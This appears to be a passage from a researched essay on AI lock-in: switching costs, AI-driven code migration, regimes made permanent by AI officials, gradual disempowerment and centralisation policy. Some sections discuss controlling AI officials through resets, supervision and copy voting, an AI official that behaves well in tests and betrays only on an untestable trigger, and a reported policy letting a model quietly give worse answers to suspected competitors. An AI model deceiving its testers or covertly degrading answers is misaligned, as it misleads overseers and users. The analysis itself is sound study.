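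So far, though, stored memories have not stopped most paying customers from leaving. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. The main AI providers kept 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year, less than many other subscription businesses, and more people switched around major model releases. Consumers cared much more about having some AI service than about which company provided it. They were becoming less likely to pay for several services at once, apparently because the services had become more alike.

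The study covers only paying subscribers, about 2.9% of American consumers. Someone who cancels may go back to the free version and keep their saved memories, so they may not have left the supplier. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* also cites PNC Bank data that show little turnover and subscriptions "getting stickier". Both findings could be right if the bank counts a household that changes supplier as still subscribing. Komoroske's argument is therefore better as a warning about what may happen than as a description of the market in early 2026.

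Agents that act through a customer's accounts also make suppliers harder to replace. A company that switches agents has to connect the new one to email, payroll and payment systems, and decide again what it may do without approval. In August 2026, 162 businesses named their main platform for running agents, and 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). This is nearly the reverse of Menlo's ranking for spending on models, so some businesses may be buying one supplier's models and running their agents on another's platform. That would make the model easier to replace, but not the platform. The sample is small, and only 18 businesses chose Anthropic. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) suggests that customers see chatbots as interchangeable. If so, integration and pricing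 may decide which suppliers keep their customers.

### What a dependent customer can demand

Switching costs can make AI systems less safe as well as more expensive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how, using a model in which a vendor supplies an AI system to a deployer, the business or agency that uses it. A regulator fines the vendor when there is usable evidence of harm, under rules that the model takes as given.

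The vendor first chooses how open to inspection the system will be and how much to do to prevent harm. The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if it meets a minimum standard of openness, and decides how closely to monitor it. Harm may then occur. Usable evidence is more likely if the system is open to inspection and the deployer monitors it closely.

Monitoring is worth paying for only if the deployer can act on the findings, for example by switching suppliers or winning compensation. Let *δ* be the share of its losses that the deployer could recover with good evidence if switching were free, and let *s* be the switching cost. The deployer's effective recourse is *δ*/(1 + *s*). Compared with free switching, a switching cost of 1 halves this recourse, and a switching cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth.

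A deployer with little recourse monitors less, so the regulator gets less evidence. The vendor then expects fewer fines and does less to prevent harm. It still meets the minimum standard of openness but never exceeds it, because more openness would cost money and make fines more likely. Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for satisfying the visible requirement while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

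In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. The table gives the paper's three results and adds the two extreme cases that follow from the same equations.

| Setting | Switching cost *s* | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching impossible | Infinite | None | 0.42 |
| High lock-in | 9 | None | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | None | 0.27 |
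| Free switching | 0 | None | 0.21 |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | Strong | 0 |

Even free switching would leave about half the harm that occurs when switching is impossible. Audits as strong as those in the last row would remove all the harm at any switching cost, because they give the regulator evidence that does not depend on the deployer. Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can become a formality, in which case they would achieve much less.

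The model's numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. It has one vendor and one round, so a safer rival cannot win the contract and a bad reputation cannot hurt the vendor later. The deployer also adopts any system that meets the openness standard, even if it can see that the vendor has done little to prevent harm, whereas real buyers have most of their bargaining power before they sign. Leaving out competition probably makes the model too pessimistic, but it also leaves out the possibility that a real supplier might raise the switching cost on purpose.

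Burnat and Davidson claim that lock-in makes proxy compliance worse, not that it is necessary for it. They also find that easier switching helps more when the deployer itself bears the harm. A bank that loses money through a faulty system has a reason to monitor it. In the benefits office, most of the harm falls on people whose claims the agents wrongly refuse, so the office might do very little monitoring even if it could easily change supplier.

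### Losing the people who could do the work

A business or agency may be free to change AI suppliers but still be unable to operate without AI. If an agency loses a tenth of its experienced caseworkers each year and hires no replacements, 59% remain after five years and 35% after ten. By then it has also lost many of the people who could train new caseworkers. The agency could switch to another supplier's AI agents, but neither supplier could restore the experienced staff it has lost.

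Uber shows an early stage of dependence on AI suppliers. Tech Times reports that AI produces about 70% of the code Uber's engineers commit, and that the company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber still has about 5,000 engineers, so it could go back to writing more code by hand if the price became too high. A company that had dismissed its engineers to pay for the AI would have to keep paying or stop writing code.

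There is little evidence on how quickly organisations lose such skills. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the erosion of local and Indigenous knowledge among the effects of building AI into social and physical systems, but it is a literature review with six interviews and concerns the environment more than office work. A shortage of skills already affects purchases, however. The executives in the January survey gave limited in-house AI talent as one reason for preferring closed models. A separate danger is that a government that no longer needs its former staff may have less reason to listen to them.

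### AI agents that do the moving

AI can also reduce switching costs by doing the migration work. The best-documented case is Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes and memory leaks came from mistakes that another language, Rust, can catch automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time to fix bugs or add features. He says he would never have done that, and that choosing a language was until recently "a one-way decision".

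In May 2026 Sumner gave the job to Anthropic's model Claude. They first wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. When one copy wrote code, at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. The first full draft did not run, and at one point there were about 16,000 errors. The copies worked through these, then the tests the new version failed.

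The translated code passed every test on every platform after 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. The result is still strong evidence that a large technical commitment can become easy to undo. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that programming languages used to be a form of lock-in but increasingly are not. He thinks Bun's developers could now abandon Rust just as easily.

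Bun suited this method because its team owned all the code and had a test suite with more than a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so the team could use them to check the new version without relying on Zig. The benefits agency has no such independent standard. It could test new agents against millions of past decisions, but agents that passed would wrongly refuse the same people. Bun had a small problem of this kind when the translation copied an old counting error, which began to cause crashes after another part of the program changed.

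A business can also become dependent on the AI tool it uses to migrate. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made the model Sumner used for the rewrite unavailable by the time Gergely met him to discuss the project. Most businesses had not yet seen such quick migrations by October 2026, when VentureBeat's respondents still reported that replacing a model took weeks of work, though some of those replacements took place before the strongest agents became available.

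### Dependence by layer

Dependence is strongest in chip manufacturing and where organizations have lost the people who could do the work without AI. It is weakest for models, because customers have several good alternatives and can usually switch within weeks or months. AI agents help most with switching suppliers when the obstacle is code that someone can test, and least when it is a contract, a missing record or a skill that nobody has kept up.

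| Layer | Who bears the switching cost | Dependence on current suppliers | Can AI agents reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their software | AI labs and cloud companies, then their customers through prices | Strong for Nvidia, though weakening; very strong for TSMC | Probably for software, but not for manufacturing |
| Cloud computing | The customer's technical staff and budget | Moderate | Partly, by rewriting software but not contracts |
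| Models | The customer's engineers | Weak to moderate | Yes, where the customer has good tests |
| Stored context | Individual users, and organisations with long records | Weak so far among paying consumers; largely unmeasured elsewhere | Only if the customer can get the records out |
| Agents connected to accounts | The customer's engineers and account holders | Probably moderate, on little evidence | Partly, since people still have to approve access |
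| Staff who can work without AI | The organisation and the people it serves | Strong once the staff have gone, but on AI in general | No, and relying on agents can make it worse |

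## How AI could make a political or economic regime last

A ruler who replaces officials and soldiers with AI no longer needs their consent. Some researchers think this could let a regime last far longer than any before it, perhaps for millions of years. Others think ordinary people could permanently lose their influence over governments and markets without any ruler planning it. Both arguments concern technology that mostly does not exist yet, but some of their steps are much better supported than others.

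### What has ended regimes so far

In their Forethought essay, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list what has made past governments unstable. The table gives the main causes and how AI might remove each.

| Cause | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death of rulers | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | Rulers who do not age, or AI systems that go on pursuing a dead ruler's goals |
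| Disloyal officials and soldiers | Coups that an army led or chose not to stop | AI staff and soldiers built to obey |
| Popular rebellion | Revolutions that succeeded although the army resisted | Constant surveillance and overwhelming force |
| Outside powers | Nazi Germany, which lost a world war after 12 years; the Aztec empire, which fell to Spain and its local allies after about a century | A world government, or defences that no rival can break |
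| New technologies | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | A ban on research, or a point at which little remains to invent |

It is unclear how much the death of rulers matters. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right if most dictators lose power long before old age, and if death matters mainly for the few who have dealt with every other threat.

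Karnofsky adds that rulers have never been able to watch everything in their countries, and that droughts and shortages have upset their plans. Most of today's governments also want to improve their societies rather than keep them as they are, though he thinks that could change once there is little left to improve.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. That seems right, but history also gives no direct evidence that a government free of all these causes of instability would last, because none has ever existed.

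### An institution run by AI

Suppose a ruling party controls every army in the world and wants a party committee to appoint all judges forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to keep such a rule in place.

The party first has to store the rule without losing its meaning. Someone will eventually have to apply a written rule to a case its drafters never imagined, such as whether an AI system can be a judge. The party could instead store an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the committee, and restart it for each new question. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

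Computers can preserve such a system almost perfectly by keeping several copies and restoring whichever version most of them share. Suppose each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted between checks. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies, 0.001% with five, and one in 80 million with nine. A fire or an earthquake could destroy many copies at once, so the party would keep them on different continents. The evidence is strongest for this step, because engineers already use error correction where mistakes would do serious damage.

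The party then needs staff who will carry out the rule. It could replace every official, soldier and engineer it depends on with AI systems, but only if those systems have the right goals from the start. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the party would face a relatively easy version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and a party with no serious rivals could use slow and expensive methods that a company with competitors could not use. The AI systems' goals would also only need to be close to the party's.

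Even well-aligned AI officials might change, because they have to learn about the world and what they learn could alter their goals, as happens with people. The party could regularly reset its AI officials to a state it had already tested. It could also have other AI systems supervise them, chosen because they had seen less of whatever might have changed the officials' goals. For important decisions, it could restart several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and take a majority vote.

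Voting among copies of an AI works well against random drift. If each of nine copies has a 10% chance of drifting independently, the chance that a majority drifts is below 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the same argument persuades all nine, voting does not reduce that risk. Testing can also fail, because an AI official could behave well in every test and betray the party only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The party would then have to rely on supervision or on reading the official's internal computations.

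If a question kept producing disagreement, the party could forbid its AI systems to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all research in philosophy or technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth because it could accept complete stagnation. They are less sure that an institution could prevent drift while continuing to learn. No AI-run institution has operated for even a few decades, so this part of the case rests almost entirely on argument.

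Finally, the party has to survive disasters and enemies. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the risk that a natural catastrophe destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a million years would be about 37%. Machines should survive natural disasters better than people, since diseases would not affect them and stored energy could power them through several years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

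Watching every human opponent could be expensive. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced Nvidia chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Running one AI watcher on that hardware for each person around the clock would have cost $87,600 per person per year. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later the annual cost would be between about $290 and $14,600 per person. Many governments could afford $290, but $14,600 is more than the average income in much of the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to make society rich enough to pay either amount. They also think the party might only need to prevent people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for space.

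The argument assumes that someone has solved alignment and that one institution already has uncontested military and economic power. Its three authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside contact with aliens. They say the arguments justify giving this at least a 20% chance of being feasible. Because these estimates concern only feasibility, a reader could accept them and still think it very improbable that anyone will build such an institution.

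### How a short rule could become a long one

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues about how likely lock-in is and adds several ways in which rulers or values might persist. A dictator who could copy minds might fill the army, the police and the cabinet with copies of himself. A government that could design its future citizens could make them want the regime, so it would not need to watch them. Societies without a dictator might give the next generation today's moral views and remove its ability to question them. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make their faith unshakeable or to prove their loyalty to a party.

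None of these technologies exists for human minds. Developers already influence the preferences of AI systems through training, but not precisely or reliably enough for this purpose.

MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which each secure period helps a regime secure a longer one, could begin without any of these tools. If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to more than a million years. The table compares two regimes that both have a 10% risk of falling in the first ten years. One still has a 10% risk in every later period, while the other's risk halves each period.

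| Periods survived | Total years | Chance of surviving if the risk stays at 10% per period | Chance if the risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 17% | 81% |

Only the second regime reaches escape velocity. The first also becomes safer, since the same risk is spread over twice as many years each time, but it will certainly fall eventually. A regime must therefore keep becoming safer at a fast enough rate. MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have started such a process, because their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years and could shape institutions that AI later enforces. But Americans have amended the Constitution and fought a civil war in that time, so it is a better example of lasting influence than of a regime that stopped changing.

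Karnofsky gives a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. An open society can choose to lock itself in at any time, and may then never get another chance to open. If its chance of becoming locked in were 0.1% each year, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be 63%. The locked-in state is like the absorbing states in the toy benefits trial, and the argument depends just as much on the chance of leaving being zero. If that chance were also 0.1% a year, the society would be open about half the time in the long run.

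MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future will be either very good or very bad, with equal odds today, a fall of a third could mean that by 2100 a well-informed observer would give one of those outcomes a probability of about 79%. It could also mean a one-third chance that the outcome is completely settled by then and a two-thirds chance that it is as open as today, so the estimate should not be read as a one-in-three chance of world dictatorship.

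The figure is MacAskill's personal view, not derived from a model, and it depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI) beginning within ten years at more than one in three.

### Rivals, hackers and rulers who change their minds

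Competition between societies may be the hardest source of change to remove. Karnofsky points out that even a government with total control at home can lose a war. One reader of the Forethought summary objected that if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another, natural selection might keep changing the world. Karnofsky thinks such a contest might favour the most aggressive and hardest-working competitors.

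MacAskill describes two ways rivals might stop competing without a world government. They could sign a treaty and have AI enforce it, if each side could verify that all the other's military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. MacAskill thinks this might be true of distant star systems, in which case the first groups to settle them could keep them indefinitely.

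Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last, and drones currently appear to favor attackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) says that a swarm of drones is now much cheaper to build than to protect against. Permanent peace between well-defended rivals is therefore a conjecture about future weapons, and there is little evidence for it in current ones.

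An automated army would also create new dangers for its owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders, foreign hackers or the company that built it could take it over through hidden instructions, even though it could not mutiny as human soldiers do. A hacker might need only one flaw that all the robots share, instead of having to persuade many soldiers as a human conspirator would. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call cybersecurity their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. These risks weaken the claim that automation makes a regime safe, though a regime that survived its first years might be able to fix such flaws.

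Rulers may also prefer to keep their options open. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could not later change. Some institutions might be permanent only to keep other choices open, for example by protecting elections from everything except the voters' own decisions.

MacAskill replies that people who have power usually want to keep it a little longer, whatever else they want. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Such cases are good evidence that rulers try to eliminate rival beliefs, but weaker evidence that they would choose a system that could never change. Still, a dictator who only ever plans twenty years ahead might end up with much the same result.

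Another objection is that values may change for good reasons. If careful thought leads every society towards similar moral views, an institution that keeps examining its values will not preserve just any goal its founders chose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that their claim would then apply only to institutions that refused to study certain questions. The party could still keep its rule about judges, but it would have to stop its AI systems from evaluating whether the rule was right.

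### Losing influence without a dictator

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to lock-in that doesn't require anyone to seize power. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. States have always needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where they say autocratic governments' investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy two generations later.

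If AI replaced most human work, people would lose the influence their work gives them, even if every law stayed the same. Caseworkers in a benefits office, for example, can strike against an unfair rule, but the AI systems that replaced them would not. A firm that insisted on keeping its staff could lose customers to cheaper rivals, and a country that protected workers could fall behind its neighbours. Companies could use their profits from automation to influence politicians and public opinion. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers depend on AI sooner.

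This starts as lock-in by adoption, but it could become lock-in by power if the owners of the AI systems no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

The effect of automation on most people's incomes depends on who owns the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if labour's share of income shrinks and governments do not redistribute, most income will go to the owners of capital and land. Ownership is already much more concentrated than income, and it would become harder to catch up by working. In an invented example, a country's output is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to capital and land. Most households together earn three-quarters of the wages. Automation then triples output to 300 but reduces wages to 5% of it, or 15.

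| Share of capital and land these households own | Their income before | Their income after | Their share of all income before | Their share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 11 | 45% | 4% |
| A quarter | 55 | 83 | 55% | 28% |
| Half | 65 | 154 | 65% | 51% |

The households in the middle row are 50% richer, but their share of the economy has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that rising prosperity could hide it. The households in the top row lose three-quarters of their income. This is closer to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities. Broad ownership would help, but it would not replace the power to strike. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could seize their shares, much as governments eventually took the property of waqfs.

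A chart in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, shows wages rising for a time and then collapsing before AI has automated every task. Simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh inspired it. If the pattern is right, people might be doing well during the years when they still had the power to demand protection. But the pattern comes from a model. *Gradual Disempowerment* also reports that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the decline its argument depends on had not yet appeared in the figures it used.

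### What oil states can show

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their people, and many of those people stay poor. Suppose a government spends 1 billion on schools, and the pupils later earn an extra 5 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back 1.5 billion. If AI cuts the extra earnings to 1 billion, the government gets back only 0.3 billion, and will fund the schools only if voters insist or it values education for other reasons.

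This step has the most historical evidence, but the evidence is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the welfare spending in Gulf monarchies such as Oman to credible threats of revolt.

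Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when governments' sources of revenue look more like those of resource-rich states than those of the average developed country. But by their figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. The source of a government's revenue is therefore not enough to show whether the curse has taken hold. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and *The Intelligence Curse* cites research finding that countries with fairly high levels of democracy avoided the political damage that oil discoveries caused elsewhere.

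Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but expect AI to make it stronger. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and offices. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would restrain a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. This doubt is plausible, and it links the economic argument to the one about loyal AI armies. But oil states still have human soldiers, so they cannot be used to test this part of the claim, which is the most important.

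### Whether people would resist

Accounts of gradual disempowerment may underestimate how strongly people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Fear of advanced AI could even change its development before it arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

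Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger traditions of workers' rights and social security than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. Countries could therefore follow different paths for a long time. This is a good objection unless competition forces the more protective countries to copy the others. It is unclear how strong that pressure would be, and neither side measures it.

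Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that economic, cultural and political pressures would reinforce one another, but they say little about when resistance might succeed. Jedlička's examples also leave this unclear. The machine-breakers had only a short-lived direct effect, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while AI still cannot do most jobs and governments still depend on human soldiers and taxpayers.

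Jedlička means the critique to widen the range of possible futures being considered, not to forecast one. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before a sudden revolt. The revolt might overthrow the regime, but if the government suppressed it, the regime could emerge stronger and delay change for decades.

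## Whether policy should target lock-in or centralisation

A ruler with a loyal AI army would lock in a regime by concentrating power. Gradual disempowerment could have much the same result while power stayed spread across thousands of firms and many countries. A government that fears both could limit how much any one company, agency or country controls, or try to keep every arrangement easy to undo, whoever runs it. These aims often lead to the same policies. They conflict when a central body offers to solve a problem that separate actors cannot, as in the proposal to merge all Western work on AGI into one project.

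### The argument in four premises

The case for making lock-in the target can be set out as follows.

1. Much of the harm of a bad regime comes from its persistence.
2. Centralisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for lock-in.
3. Centralisation can bring benefits, including the power to coordinate a change that nobody can make alone.
4. Policy can act on lock-in directly, for example through expiry dates or a right to take one's data to a rival.

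If all four premises hold, a government that opposes centralisation as such will miss some lock-ins and give up some benefits, so it should target lock-in and treat centralisation as one possible cause. No author seems to state all four together, so this version of the argument is a reconstruction.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, come closest to addressing this question. They used the history of trade and environmental treaties to examine whether the world needs a single organisation for AI. They found that the World Trade Organization is so powerful that countries negotiating environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental law has no such body, and for years one treaty encouraged the use of chemicals that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. But central bodies are slow to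 set up, and one that doesn't work can block better efforts. Tariff talks among 19 countries took 8 months in 1947, while a round with 125 parties that began in 1986 took 91 months.

Cihon and his co-authors conclude that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than having many separate ones. They also argue that centralised institutions are not inherently brittle, and that brittleness depends far more on design, such as whether the founding agreement has an expiry clause. They address most of the four premises, but only for international institutions.

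The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument about national politics in *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988). He complains that thinkers from Plato to Marx asked who should rule, and would ask instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. For AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the right to leave a provider is what turns its other principles into rights, although it also calls for a federation that no single company controls. Komoroske separates lock-in from centralisation more sharply, arguing in Techdirt that a few companies may have to build the models but need not also hold everyone's stored memories.

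Simple arithmetic illustrates the first premise. Suppose a regime does harm *h* each year and has a chance *q* of ending at the close of each year. It lasts 1/*q* years on average, so its expected total harm is *h*/*q*. Raising *q* from 2% to 10% shortens the regime's average life from 50 years to 10 and removes 80% of the expected harm, as much as cutting *h* by 80% would. But some regimes also do irreparable damage *D* at the outset, so their expected total harm is *D* + *h*/*q*, and making them easier to leave does not reduce *D*.

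### Four combinations

The table gives one historical and one AI example of each combination. The AI example in the top right cell is hypothetical.

| | Reversible | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Intelsat, the international satellite organisation; an AI company's rule about how its model treats rival developers | Soviet central planning; a single AGI project that has overtaken every rival |
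| Dispersed | Start-ups in Silicon Valley; businesses choosing among AI models | The city built for cars; a race to build more powerful AI |

Intelsat began in the 1960s under interim terms that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the members had promised to renegotiate, and new terms took effect in 1973. Intelsat lost its dominance to national satellite systems, then regional ones, then fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001.

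The AI example took much less time. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which its model could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing systems. The company dropped the policy after researchers objected. The decision was easy to undo, but only Anthropic could undo it, and Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

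The example of the car-built city comes from Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic of the 1970s whose ideas Alex Chalmers discusses in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. As cars spread, shops and homes moved apart until people could no longer get where they needed to go on foot. A court can't break up this lock-in as it would a monopoly, because it consists of millions of separate decisions about where to live and build.

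A race to build AI can trap its participants in a different way. In this invented example, two countries each decide whether to pause or continue. The table shows what the first country gets.

| First country's choice | If the second country pauses | If the second country races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

The first country gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whatever the second does. The second faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is harder to escape than driving on the left. Once all Swedes had changed sides, none wanted to change back, but two countries that have agreed to pause can each still gain 1 by cheating. If inspectors catch cheating half the time, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter it.

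*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a way out in which countries together halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without such grave risks. Somebody would have to check that they complied, so leaving a dispersed lock-in may take a more centralised arrangement, as in the third premise. However, this result depends on the payoffs. If both governments believed that winning the race would probably end in disaster, racing alone might be worth less than 3, and an agreement to pause would need much less enforcement.

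### Counting parties and firms

Dispersing power can even make a regime harder to remove. Popper argues this about proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes and so tends to produce many parties and coalition governments. Suppose the governing party falls from 46% of the seats to 40%, its main rival rises to 48%, and a small party holds the remaining 12%. The governing party can stay in office by forming a coalition with the small party, since together they hold 52%. Popper prefers two large parties because voters can then dismiss the one in power. He reasons from incentives rather than from data on how often governments change, and he admits that a two-party system holds back new parties.

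Economists have a similar argument about firms. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter at no disadvantage to those already there, and leave without losing what they spent to get in. Suppose the only firm in such a market has costs of 100 per unit and charges 120. A newcomer can sell at 115, earn 15 on each unit and leave when the first firm cuts its price. The threat of such entry alone keeps the first firm's profits at a normal level. In Baumol's theory, a second producer is enough to bring prices down to the cost of the last unit, and further producers don't lower them any more.

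But suppose the newcomer must spend 1 million that it cannot get back, and expects to sell 20,000 units before the first firm responds. It would earn 300,000 on those sales, a net loss of 700,000, so it stays out and the first firm can keep charging 120. Baumol accepts that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. Bailey and Panzar, in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, thought air routes between two cities came close, since a rival can fly its planes in and later use them elsewhere. Shepherd (1995), in *Contestability vs. Competition*, replies that the theory's assumptions are extremely strict and that its results no longer hold when a market departs slightly from them.

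Shepherd's objection matters a great deal for AI. A lab that spends billions training a model and then fails to find customers can sell its chips but cannot recover the cost of the training run. Leading AI development is therefore far from contestable, and a regulator can learn more from the number of developers than from the number of airlines on a route.

### The case for targeting centralisation

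All the routes to a lasting AI-run dictatorship begin with an institution that has no serious rival. Even people who study lock-in directly worry about concentration. In *Organisation-Level Lock-In Risk Interventions*, written for Formation Research, alamerton (2025) argues that existing organisations lend themselves to lock-in because they concentrate power. The second premise therefore needs qualifying for dictatorship, where centralisation may not be sufficient but is very close to necessary. Not every lock-in by power needs centralisation, though. Unions, employers and workers with generous plans defended the American tax exemption for health insurance with no one in charge of them.

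Centralisation is also easier to see early. A regulator can count AGI projects or measure market shares today, but may discover that a system is locked in only when someone tries to leave it. Early counts can still mislead. In September 2025, *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) put the alliance of Microsoft and OpenAI at about 70% of the commercial market for language models, and Nvidia at about 92% of the market for the specialised chips used to train them. By May 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of models. Nvidia still led in chips. Both shares had looked alarming, but switching costs would have better indicated which was likely to last.

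A regulator can measure switching costs in an ordinary market by asking customers how long their last change of supplier took, or by having an agency rehearse a switch. Nobody can rehearse dissolving a project that has just built AGI, so in such one-off cases concentration is probably the best early warning available, and a government should act on it.

A short monopoly of force can also do permanent harm. A government with unmatched weapons could kill its opponents within months, and voting it out afterwards would not bring them back. This harm is the *D* in the formula, and the argument for targeting lock-in does not address it. Limits on who may command an army or an AI system of comparable power are worth having even if the command would last only a few months. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that safety rules restricting who may develop powerful models could themselves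 create an imbalance that society could not undo. But dispersal can also cause harm of this kind. Konwinski, who argues for open research, accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and the harm from an epidemic would be irreversible even if a small group caused it.

The fourth premise also has a weakness, because people in authority may remove the safeguards that others put in place, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out. A president could extend an emergency power on the day it was due to expire. Rules against centralisation have the same problem, since governments can also waive competition law, and Frey says Beijing applies its own selectively. But dispersal has one advantage over a written safeguard. Once several independent organisations exist, each has its own staff, money and reasons to resist being absorbed, so their independence does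 not depend only on one ruler's promise.

### Frey on experiment

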